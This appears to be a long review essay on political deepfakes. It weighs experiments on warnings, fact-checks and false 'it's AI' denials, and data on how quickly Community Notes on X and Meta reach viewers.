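The researchers concede part of this. They call the set-up a "nested fiction" and say they cannot rule out that some of the effect came from participants losing track of which layer the question was about. They reply that the written explanations dealt with the evidence inside the story and that none suggested confusion. But a participant who took the clip as a scene in a story would not have sounded confused. One participant explained a guilty verdict by writing "He admitted that he took the money", which is what someone would write after watching a film.

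A result in Experiment 1 also gives the critic some support. The 52 warned participants who thought the video was a deepfake averaged 0.87 on the guilt scale, the same as all 75 warned participants, so the 23 who were not convinced must have given Carter about the same rating. If participants had been weighing the video as evidence, those who thought it might be real should have found him guiltier. In Experiments 2 and 3, the people who called the video fake did give lower ratings than the warned groups as a whole, so the Experiment 1 result may be chance.

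The researchers also consider demand effects, which arise when participants guess what an experiment is for and answer accordingly. A participant might suspect a trick and decide that the supposed deepfake was real, which would have been correct in the groups that saw real footage with a false warning. They reply that no written answer hinted at such guessing, and that even people who thought the video was fake gave higher guilt ratings than the control group. This deals well with participants who distrusted the warning, but less well with those who were shown one video, asked one question about guilt, and assumed the researchers wanted them to use the video.

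### An accusation from a fake witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two larger experiments that meet some of these objections, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Each experiment had 1,250 British participants, about 250 to a group. Everyone first read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash that left a woman with fractured ribs and a head injury. It included a comment on the state of the roads from a fictitious local politician, Christian Whittaker. The control group saw no video, so its members had no particular reason to suspect him. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers asked about Whittaker's guilt after other questions, such as whether the police had handled the case well.

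The remaining participants watched a podcast clip in which a woman claims to have seen the crash and names Whittaker as the driver. The researchers had generated the clip with the commercial tool Synthesia. Half of these participants first read a warning for at least five seconds. It stated that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". The warning on the bribery video had not addressed whether the accusation was true.

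As in the video about James Talarico, the impersonated person (here the witness) is not the one with the most at stake.

The warning made people trust the video less and lowered their ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but those ratings stayed well above the control group's. The published test statistics imply that the warning undid roughly 40 per cent of the fake's effect in the first experiment. The groups were large enough that the remaining effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

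Spearing and colleagues also tested whether a warning works better when viewers have another reason to doubt the speaker. In the first experiment they gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that people rate foreign-accented speakers as less credible. Contrary to their prediction, participants believed the Indian-accented version more and were less likely to think it was a deepfake, and the warning worked equally well on both. The researchers suggest that British listeners notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is their own. If so, a fake in an accent its audience seldom hears may be harder to spot, which matters for politicians whose voices are unfamiliar to many of their viewers.

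In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered the guilt ratings but did not make the warning more effective. The warning helped more when the voice-over had praised her, probably because participants then had more trust in her to lose.

Together, the warning and the attack cut the fake's effect by about half, compared with its effect on viewers who heard the voice-over praise the witness and got no warning. Rough estimates from the test statistics put the reduction at about a third for the warning alone and 40 per cent for the attack alone. No group heard a neutral introduction, so some of that 40 per cent may be due to the praise raising trust rather than the attack lowering it.

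Attacking the speaker is a flawed remedy because the woman in a real deepfake of this kind would herself be impersonated. Spearing and colleagues warn that discrediting her would harm her over something she never said. In a faked confession, the speaker is also the accused, so the attack would only add to the harm. The researchers were interested in how people process warnings, and they do not recommend the tactic.

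They explain the remaining effect by a gap in the story: someone drove the car, and without Whittaker the case has no suspect. The results for the bribery video fit this account. If Carter's confession is fake, perhaps no bribe ever happened and there is nothing to explain, and the warning undid about 63 per cent of the effect, compared with roughly a third to two fifths in the crash experiments. But this is only a hint, because the bribery figure could be as low as a third and the two sets of experiments used different countries, warnings and questions. A direct test would be to tell some viewers who the real driver was and see whether Whittaker's rating returned to the control group's.

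Some of the remaining suspicion may also be reasonable. A warning that the content is "likely" to be false leaves open that it is true, so a careful reader would suspect Whittaker slightly more than someone who had never heard the accusation. This difference seems too small to explain half or more of the effect, but researchers could avoid the question by stating flatly that the accusation is false. However, the warning filled the screen by itself for five seconds, and Spearing and colleagues expect ordinary labels, which people can easily overlook, to do worse.

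### Fakes that hurt real politicians without convincing people

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of invented characters. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) asked whether a fake has to be credible to do harm. They showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and included no correction.

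The genuine video came from an interview with Vatican News in which von der Leyen stresses the importance of Christian values in Europe. The control group saw it with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption falsely claiming she had admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. One of these groups saw the genuine video, another saw a cheapfake spliced with sound from other interviews, and the third saw a deepfake in which a voice imitator, with matching lip movements, says that Christian refugees from Ukraine are "particularly welcome".

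Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four versions, about a point below the genuine video on a seven-point scale. Yet it was the only one that significantly lowered their view of von der Leyen's integrity, from 4.06 in the control group to 3.54. Those who saw the deepfake also believed more strongly that she favoured Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47), and the cheapfake had a similar effect (4.25). The misleading caption on genuine footage was more credible than the deepfake but did not significantly change that belief or participants' opinion of her.

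Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people's memory of seeing and hearing von der Leyen appear to say the words overrode their doubts about the video. This resembles the account in which people recall a false detail without its correction, except that here the doubts came from the viewers themselves. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot identify the mechanism.

The average may also reflect a large drop among a minority who believed the deepfake, even if most people rejected it. The researchers checked whether the video's credibility explained its effect on beliefs about von der Leyen's refugee policy and found no sign that it did, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, they report no such check for her integrity rating, and they measured the false belief with a single question.

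In an unplanned analysis, the deepfake hurt von der Leyen more among participants with stronger anti-immigration views, which the researchers attribute to the video showing her supporting Ukrainian refugees. If those participants marked her down for a position she really holds, even a perfect correction of the fake would not win them back.

A test of the pessimistic view on real politicians also needs a correction, because doubting a video is different from reading a fact-check of it. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports an experiment that included a correction. The team ran it in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and published the results in *Communication Research* in March 2026.

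As Petrova describes it, participants saw either a genuine political address or a deepfake that contradicted the politician's positions. The American deepfake had Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one had Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue about protecting Dutch traditions. Before the video, some participants read general advice on spotting fabricated news. Others read a fact-check straight after the video that refuted the deepfake's claims point by point, in the style of a professional fact-checking organisation. The team surveyed everyone at the start, two days later and three days after that.

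Participants in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Opinions fell most among the politicians' supporters, while people who already disliked them had low opinions that could not fall much further. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even worse of her, although they found it no more believable the second time. The deepfakes did not change participants' views on the issues, so seeing Pelosi appear to approve of the Capitol riot did not make them view it more favorably.

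The general advice had almost no measurable effect. The fact-check made people even less likely to believe the videos, but it did not restore the politicians' reputations, even though it was detailed and came as promptly as possible. This is what one would expect from Thorson's belief echoes. The damage did not outlast the fact-check by long, however, as Petrova also reports that it had largely faded by the last survey.

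It is harder to say how badly the fact-check failed. Petrova writes that fact-checking did not undo the "total" harm, but also that it "completely failed" to reverse it. The first claim could be true even if the fact-check undid 80 per cent of the harm, while the second means it undid almost none. The choice of videos may also have limited the fact-check's effect. The statements were so out of character that many viewers had already rejected them, so a correction could do little for those viewers. The deepfakes also used voice actors and had small visual glitches, which would have made them even easier to reject.

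Dan's fact-check removed most or all of the damage, but Dan had invented the politician, so no participant could have been a long-standing supporter. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, supporters' opinions fell furthest.

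## The view that corrections reach too few people, too late

Dan, Hameleers, and Clark and Lewandowsky all showed participants their corrections directly. Online, a person may watch a fake and never return to the post where a note appears hours later. Those who stress reach argue that the quality of the refutation matters little if most of the people who need it never see it.

Most of the measurements come from community notes on X, because X publishes the notes and their ratings, and because each note sits under the misleading post, where anyone who opens the post after the note appears can read it. Nobody can calculate the reach of a denial this way when a politician posts it on a separate page. The measurements cover misleading posts of every kind, not only deepfakes.

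### How long a note takes

X displayed about one in ten of the Community Notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256), according to Laprevotte (2026) in *Needs More Ratings*. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that this proportion had broadly declined since May 2024. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew by 59 per cent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent.

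These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, since several people may write notes on one post and some notes deserve to fail. But counting posts instead of notes gives a similar picture. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites a study of misleading posts on X for which somebody had written an accurate note. Users never saw the note on 74 per cent of those posts. The Board also cites an analysis of five high-profile accounts that pushed false information during the 2024 Southport riots in Britain and amassed over 430 million views. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note.

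When a helpful note appears, it comes a median of 15.3 hours after the post, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). The mean is 65.7 hours, because some notes arrive many days late. Someone has to write the note and then enough people have to rate it, and the two stages take about equally long. For posts about health, *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median of six to seven hours before the first note and another six to seven before raters reached a verdict, with little difference between text, images and video. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), also on health posts, put the first stage at 10.4 hours and the second at 7.2. Writers may have become faster since X began to accept notes from AI tools in July 2025, though differences between the two samples may also explain the gap.

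X's scoring formula accounts for much of the second delay. It estimates how helpful raters find a note beyond what their usual generosity and viewpoint would predict, and it marks that average down when there are few ratings. By Laprevotte's analysis, a note passes X's main test only if

average excess helpfulness ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 9 ÷ number of ratings)

where the 9 is rounded from 8.97. A note with 9 ratings needs an average of 0.80, whereas one with 90 ratings needs only 0.44. The rule stops a few friends from voting a note through, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few raters visit. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undisplayed notes that had passed every other check and found that a third already had a high enough average and lacked only volume. Among those at least six months old, 44 per cent had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. In late 2025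 X added a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

Laprevotte proposes to display a note once its ratings are stronger than those of at least five notes that X has already displayed. In a test on X's own data, this rule would have displayed 39 per cent more notes. But the notes that X displayed anyway would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner, after allowing for X's processing delays. The rule would also make abuse easier, because five coordinated accounts could push through 17.7 per cent of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0 per cent now. A faster vote is therefore unlikely to solve the timing problem by itself, and some of the delay protects genuine videos from false notes.

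*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of displayed Community Notes later disappeared, and that notes on political posts were more likely to do so. Notes on posts with pictures or video were more stable, which is somewhat encouraging for people impersonated in deepfakes.

People often doubt a post before it displays a note. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) examined 29,294 posts about which users had asked Grok, the chatbot built into X. Only 968 of them, or 3.3 per cent, ever displayed a note, and in 94 per cent of those cases someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. The 3.3 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many false posts receive a correction, since Grok judged many of the posts to be true.

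### The views that come before the note

The best estimate of how much these delays matter comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Between March and June 2023, they tracked 40,078 posts on X with a proposed note, recording views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights to match the post's history up to the moment its note went up. They measured the note's effect as the difference between the post and this average afterwards.

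The average post reached 2.73 million views with notes and would have reached an estimated 2.89 million without them. Notes reduced views by 13.5 per cent after they appeared but by only 5.5 per cent in total, which implies that about 59 per cent of the views came before the note. The same calculation for reposts gives 75 per cent, close to the roughly 80 per cent of engagement that Laprevotte cites from earlier studies, so reposts evidently happen earlier than views.

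This limits how much harm a note can undo. If every view were a different person and every viewer were equally affected, a note that worked perfectly on everyone who saw it would undo 41 per cent of the harm from an average noted post. If the note undid 63 per cent of the effect in each person who saw it, as the specific warning did in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, it would undo about 26 per cent of the harm. Notes would undo none of the harm from the many misleading posts that never display one.

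Early notes do much better. The table gives the results for reposts, by how long after the post the note appeared.

| Note appeared after | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| 47 hours or more | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Slaughter and colleagues caution that the differences between rows are associations, since posts that receive quick notes may differ in other ways. Still, for notes that appeared within two days, the effect on later sharing changed fairly little with the delay, but the effect on total sharing fell to about a sixth of its size. A note on the second day still discourages sharing, but by then most of the sharing has already happened.

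The gap between the two columns also helps to explain why studies of notes seem to contradict each other. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 per cent, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A large effect on posts with notes can nearly disappear in the total, which also includes views from before the notes appeared and posts that never got one.

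These data are from 2023. X has since sped up its software and now automatically attaches an existing note to other posts with the same image or link, which should help with copies of a deepfake. Slaughter and colleagues expect these changes to reduce engagement further.

In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported that false stories on Twitter spread farther than true ones, in longer and wider chains of reposts. Slaughter and colleagues recount a later analysis of the same data, which compared false and true stories that had reached the same number of people and found that the chains had the same shape. False stories still reached more people, but they seem to have travelled in much the same way as true ones. That result doesn't rule out a true denial travelling as far as the fake, if enough people want to pass it on. Denials are more likely to be held back because they make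 duller stories and start later.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Before Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, it could show a post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advertisement if a fact-checker rated it "false", "altered" or "partly false", according to the Oversight Board. Meta also put a notice on the post and told the person who had posted it. A community note does not limit a post's distribution in any of these ways. It appears as a banner at the bottom of the post, and users have to click to read the full text.

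For American users, the change removed a remedy that could reduce the number of future viewers. But contributors can add notes to politicians' posts, whereas Meta did not let fact-checkers rate politicians' own speech. This would matter if a candidate shared a deepfake of a rival. Meta also notifies people who reposted or commented on a post before its note appeared, though not the larger number who only watched.

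Meta published few notes at first. In September 2025 it said it had published 6 per cent of more than 15,000 submitted notes, or roughly 900, and by the end of that month the total had passed 2,000, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. Those notes were for all American users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

It is hard to say whether Americans now see more or fewer corrections. Meta gave the Board its figures on speed and publication in confidence, and the Board did not evaluate how well the notes work in the United States. The old system was also slow. According to research that Laprevotte cites, the median fact-check by a professional organisation during the 2022 midterm elections came four days after the false story first appeared. By that measure, the change may not have slowed corrections much, and the clearer loss is the power to reduce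 a fake's distribution.

Meta still uses fact-checkers in other countries, although the Board notes reports of reduced funding for 2026. It also still removes some misinformation everywhere. *Community Notes PAO*, Meta's response to the Board's opinion (updated June 2026), lists the kinds it removes, including content likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. A deepfake of an official announcing the wrong election date would presumably qualify, but a fake confession to bribery probably would not, so correcting it would depend on a note.

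### Copies and private chats

A correction attached to one post does not appear on copies of the video elsewhere. *Community Notes Across Platforms* found claims on Bluesky, a smaller network, that had received a helpful note on X. Some of the Bluesky posts appeared after the note, so a shared system could have corrected them immediately. Others appeared before it, so only a correction added later could have reached their readers.

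Corrections are even harder to deliver in private messages. Meta's notes cover only public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so a deepfake forwarded on WhatsApp arrives without one, even if the original on Facebook has a note by then. A correction gets into the chat only if a member posts it there. Because WhatsApp encrypts its messages, neither Meta nor a fact-checker can see which chats a fake has reached, and nobody can count its viewers. The reach of corrections on such apps is therefore largely guesswork. People in those chats may still hear a denial on the television news.

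Telegram lies somewhere in between, because its channels are open to anyone but it moderates them lightly. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The gen-ai.news article *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks. The article argues that part of the audience for such a fake never sees the rebuttal and another part dismisses it as propaganda. That is plausible, but the article gives no view count for any denial, so readers cannot tell how large either part was.

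### Famous and private people

The total for the lawmakers is close to the 120,000 views that one copy of the Zelensky deepfake got on Twitter. But Zelensky's reply went out on three services, and news outlets around the world repeated it. Famous people seem to avoid much of the problem, because reporters cover their denials and followers share them.

Those followers may also be the right audience for a denial. The Pelosi and Buma deepfakes did the most damage among the politicians' own supporters, who are the most likely to follow a politician's account. A denial that reached only a fifth of the fake's viewers could then undo more than a fifth of the repairable harm.

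View counts cannot show whether a denial reached the people who saw the fake. If a fake has a million views and the denial has two million, the denial might have reached everyone who saw the fake or none of them. To measure the overlap, a researcher would have to ask a sample of people whether they saw each, or follow the same accounts over time.

Fame gives less protection where hostile or foreign media control what people hear. After a deepfake showed Donald Trump threatening Vladimir Putin, VOA's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* reported that Andrey Isayev, a member of Russia's lower house of parliament, had complained that Trump threatened "our president rather rudely". More journalists check Trump's words than almost anyone else's, but the fake still fooled a legislator.

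A private person has no newspaper waiting to report the denial, and the note system favours posts that are already popular. Meta's queue of notes that need ratings gives priority to recent notes and to posts with many views. On X, a note on an obscure post may never get enough ratings to pass the formula. X lets ordinary users request a note, but *Request a Note* (2025) found that requests usually come later than the notes. Contributors with a strong record receive an alert after the fifth request, and the alerts seem to have prompted notes on only 12.1 per cent of eligible posts.

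One counterargument is that a denial can reach most of a fake's audience when that audience is small. A deepfake of a teacher may circulate mainly among the families of one school, and a letter from the head could reach nearly all of them by the next morning. No president can reach a national audience so fully and so quickly. But the teacher is much worse off once the fake spreads beyond the school, because the strangers who saw it will never get the letter.

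### When a denial spreads the fake

A denial can also expose people to a fake they would otherwise have missed. The figures here are invented to compare this harm with the denial's benefit. One viewer-equivalent is the harm the fake does to one person who sees it without seeing a correction.

Suppose 1,000,000 people see a fake, and the denial reaches 20 per cent of them and undoes 80 per cent of the effect on each. The denial then removes 16 per cent of the total effect, which is equal to the full effect on 160,000 viewers. Now suppose news coverage of the denial shows the fake to 2,000,000 new people. Even if only 5 per cent of the usual effect remains in each of them, that adds the equivalent of 100,000 viewers, and the net gain falls to 60,000. At 3,200,000 new people, the gain disappears.

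The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. A figure that low is reasonable when the denial only mentions the fake, because people who first hear of a fake from its denial have good reason to dismiss it. It is less reasonable when a news programme plays the clip. In the bribery experiment, participants who read a warning and then watched the whole deepfake still showed about 37 per cent of its effect. The table varies only this assumption.

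| Effect left in each new person | Net gain with 2,000,000 new people | New people at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 20% | −240,000 | 800,000 |
| 37% | −580,000 | about 430,000 |

The size of the original audience matters as much. If only 10,000 people saw the fake, and a denial reached 80 per cent of them and undid 80 per cent of the effect in each, it would remove 6,400 viewer-equivalents. Coverage that reached the same 2,000,000 new people would add 100,000, even if it had only 5 per cent of the fake's effect on each of them, and the impersonated person would end up with about ten times the original harm.

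Evidence that corrections spread fakes is limited and concerns notes. When a note appeared 47 hours or more after the post, Slaughter and colleagues found that later views were 13.6 per cent higher and replies 27 per cent higher than they would have been without it. Likes and reposts still fell, so the new viewers were apparently not endorsing the post. Posts with few reposts also often gained a little attention from a note. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites a study in which accounts gained likes and followers after one of their posts received a note. On average, though, notes reduced views in Slaughter and colleagues' data, and the increases came on posts that had already gone quiet or had never drawn much attention.

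A denial by the impersonated person is more likely than a note to expose new people to the fake. A note appears only under the fake, so it can bring in new viewers only if it revives the post. A denial reaches the person's own followers and the readers of any newspaper that picks it up, and many of those readers have never heard of the fake. Replying only where the fake appeared, or writing directly to the people likely to have seen it, keeps more of the benefit and adds fewer new viewers.

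Silence therefore makes most sense when few people have seen the fake, it has stopped spreading, and a public denial would reach a far larger audience. It makes less sense while the fake is still spreading, because people who hear the denial first will be readier to doubt the fake when they see it, a benefit the calculation above leaves out. The impersonated person usually has to choose before knowing how far the fake will spread. If the notes are any guide, a denial delayed until then would do little to stop reposts, since notes that came after two days prevented about one repost in a thousand.

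## The view that false denials make true ones less believable

On this view, a true denial persuades fewer people as false denials become more common, however many viewers it reaches.

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron argued in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that guilty people can benefit from the technology in two ways. They can produce altered footage that seems to contradict an accusation, though an expert may expose it. They can also denounce an authentic recording as a deepfake, which takes no skill. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. They expected it to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because people who know that convincing fakes exist are more likely to believe such a claim.

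Their main concern was that liars would escape blame. A short calculation helps to answer the separate question of how much false denials harm honest victims.

### What a denial proves

Consider again the mayor whom a video shows confessing to a bribe. Suppose that viewers who have just watched it think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is fake. Suppose also that an innocent mayor would always deny it, and that a guilty one would deny it with probability d. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

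odds of a fake after the denial = odds before ÷ d

where the odds are the chance that the recording is fake divided by the chance that it is genuine. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. If only one guilty mayor in ten would cry deepfake, the denial raises the odds to 2.5, which is a 71 per cent chance. If half of them would, the odds rise only to 0.5, or 33 per cent. If every guilty mayor would, the odds stay at 0.25 and the denial tells viewers nothing.

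| Chance that a guilty person denies (d) | Chance of a fake after the denial, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |

The right-hand column describes viewers who already had reason to doubt the video, perhaps because the voice sounded wrong or because they had always found the mayor honest. As denials become less believable, victims depend more on viewers having such reasons.

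Not all innocent people deny. If 80 per cent of them do, a denial multiplies the odds that the recording is fake by 0.8 ÷ d, where d is the share of guilty people who deny. If d is 90 per cent, a denial slightly lowers the chance that the recording is fake. And if nearly all innocent people deny while some guilty people stay silent, viewers have good reason to take silence as an admission, so a victim who stays silent to avoid spreading the fake may look guilty.

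Nobody has counted how many guilty people falsely call a real recording a deepfake, so d is unknown. It must also vary from case to case, since someone who expects reporters to find the original recording has less to gain from lying.

### Officials who blamed AI for real footage

Public figures were dismissing real recordings as fake before convincing deepfakes existed. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed them, as Schiff, Schiff and Bueno recount in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Artificial intelligence has since made the same excuse more plausible for officials.

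In 2025 a video that seemed to show Emmanuel Macron's wife pushing him spread online. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, a senior adviser to the French president suggested to reporters that AI might have generated it, before anyone had checked. The president's office acknowledged that the footage was genuine only after the Associated Press had published the whole video. A few weeks earlier, Macron had been the target of a viral disinformation campaign. That probably made the adviser's suggestion easier to believe, so real victims of fakes may also be the best placed to issue false denials.

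The same year, reporters asked President Trump about footage of someone throwing an object out of an upper window of the White House. Trump replied, "No, that's probably AI," although his press team had already indicated that the video was real, the newspaper Sentinel Colorado reported. Trump had made a similar claim in 2023 about an advertisement that included footage of him stumbling over words. The Lincoln Project, the anti-Trump group behind the advertisement, told the Associated Press that it had not used AI, according to The Star's *Fake news?* (2025).

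In Nigeria, Senator Adams Oshiomhole said that a viral video was AI-generated, but the fact-checking organisation Dubawa concluded that it was not. Dubawa says many newsrooms struggle to get forensic tools, so its fact-checkers have to work much harder to show that a real video is real.

Some claims are harder to classify. In October 2026, after riots in France, Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery. As the newsletter Popular AI points out in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (2026), he did not say which images he meant. Both real and fabricated pictures of the riots were circulating, so the accusation may well have been true of some, but a listener could apply it to any picture they disliked.

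In the French and American cases, the claim failed quickly because someone else had the full video or had already confirmed it. None of these reports measured whether the claim had changed anyone's opinion before then.

### Whether a false denial pays

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured this in five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers chose politicians who were neither in office nor running for it. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the scandal while others read a text based on a transcript.

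Some participants then read a response that the researchers had written in the politician's name, and others read no response. In one version, the politician said the story was false and stressed how hard it is to know what to believe. In another, the politician said it was false and blamed opponents. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The table shows the gain in this score compared with no response, in standard deviations, which allow comparisons between different scales.

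| Response | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that stresses uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Claim that blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, a single false denial of a text report cut the share of participants who said they would not support the politician from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Opposition also fell among people from the other party.

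Only one of the four tests against video showed a gain. Schiff and colleagues think people find video harder to fake, so they find the denial less credible. But the denials were also worded differently. In the video version, the politician said the recording was a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. In the text version, the politician only had to say that the story was false.

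The video results are also less conclusive than they look. Each video group in 2021 had only about 420 people, too few to reliably detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, which is roughly half the gain from the same claims against text. The one significant gain for video came in the 2022 experiment, when the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent. That would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction, but the researchers note that the 2022 experiment also followed an election and used a different pool of participants. All of this work predates the video generators whose clips reviewers in 2026 failed to recognise more than half the time.

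In another of the five experiments, with 2,996 people and text only, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim that stresses uncertainty with a simple denial and an apology. The claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the simple denial, and the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.167). If "that's misinformation" helps hardly more than "I never said that", modern fakery may have added little to the old problem of false denials. Schiff and colleagues point out, however, that simple denials may also work better now than they used to.

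It is less clear that the false claims worked by changing what people believed. In four of the experiments, belief in the story did not consistently fall. In the fifth, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44 per cent believed so when the politician stayed silent, compared with 35 or 36 per cent after a false claim. Some of the extra support may therefore have come from people who still thought the story was true but liked seeing the politician fight back, and Bayes' rule does not explain that part of the gain.

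These experiments tested lies, but they also bear on honest victims. Viewers can't tell whether a denial is true, so a denial that does little for a liar may do equally little for someone telling the truth. Schiff and colleagues write that people who rebut actual deepfakes may find "no truth-teller's dividend either". This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the fake is as convincing as the genuine footage in the experiment. Viewers who have noticed an odd accent or stiff lips start with more doubt, so the same denial will do more to convince them that the video is fake.

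### The German experiment that found a dividend for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that false denials fail against video. They objected that half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and that people tend to believe what they have seen before. They also expected that viewers had become more likely to suspect deepfakes since those experiments.

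In early 2024, the researchers showed 182 people, recruited through German-language social media and a survey platform, a genuine clip of an American state politician with slurred speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, whom most Germans would not know. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media alongside an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an invented statement that the video was a deepfake or an invented apology, and rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7.

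| | Phelan: deepfake claim | Phelan: apology | Comey: deepfake claim | Comey: apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated? (4 = undecided) | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Politicians scored more than a point higher on leadership when they made the claim than when they apologized. That difference is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage that a false claim had over an apology in the American text experiment.

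The sample was small, but that alone can't explain the result, because the difference was nearly seven times its standard error. The more serious limitation is that the participants were mostly students (almost 63 per cent), were 30 years old on average, and were judging foreign politicians in a foreign language. Voters who already had an opinion of Phelan might have reacted much less to either statement.

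A bigger problem is that Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the denial helping and how much from the apology hurting. There can be many explanations for a slur, and the apology confirmed the most damaging one. If a silent politician would have scored 4.2, about the average after the deepfake claim, the apology caused the whole gap, but if the score would have been 3, the whole gap came from the denial.

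The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points) arose because people who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think the video was manipulated, which suggests that the apology mattered a good deal. Participants were also unsure about the videos whatever the politician said. Even those who read Phelan's apology, which accepted that the video was real, averaged 4.09 when asked whether someone had manipulated it, almost exactly "undecided".

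The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared false denials with different responses. Schiff and colleagues found that a false denial rarely works better than silence against video, and Grohmann and colleagues found that it works much better than an apology. To settle the remaining disagreement, researchers would need to show unfamiliar videos to a broad sample and compare silence, a simple denial, a deepfake claim and an apology in the same experiment.

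Apologising and denying are both real options for a guilty politician, so the comparison between them still matters. If apologising does a whole standard deviation of damage and denying does none, more guilty people will deny, which will raise d and make honest denials less believable.

No study described here tests that last step directly. Researchers would have to show some participants several exposed false denials, then a true denial by someone else, and compare their responses with those of participants who saw only the true denial. The nearest evidence is mildly reassuring. Schiff and colleagues found that a false claim did not change trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on it either.

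### A false denial that failed in Sudan

The experiments measured reactions immediately after the denial, before any journalist or opponent could answer it, but on social media other people answer within minutes. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined one such case from the war in Sudan. In the summer of 2023, someone leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and others discussing the country's 2018 revolution in damaging terms. Ardol claimed on X that AI had produced it, but later investigations showed that it was authentic.

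Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement. The writers distrusted Ardol's claim in 91.4 per cent of them and trusted it in 1.9 per cent (two comments). Many argued that AI could not have produced the insider jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Others cited Ardol's reputation, and a few said he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking.

This is good evidence that a false denial can fail badly in public, but weak evidence about what Sudanese people in general believed. The most-liked comments under a politician's post come from people who care enough to reply, so they miss readers who quietly accepted the denial. The best argument against Ardol would also be weaker today, because voice generators are much better than they were in 2023 and listeners have less reason to think they can't produce jokes and interruptions.

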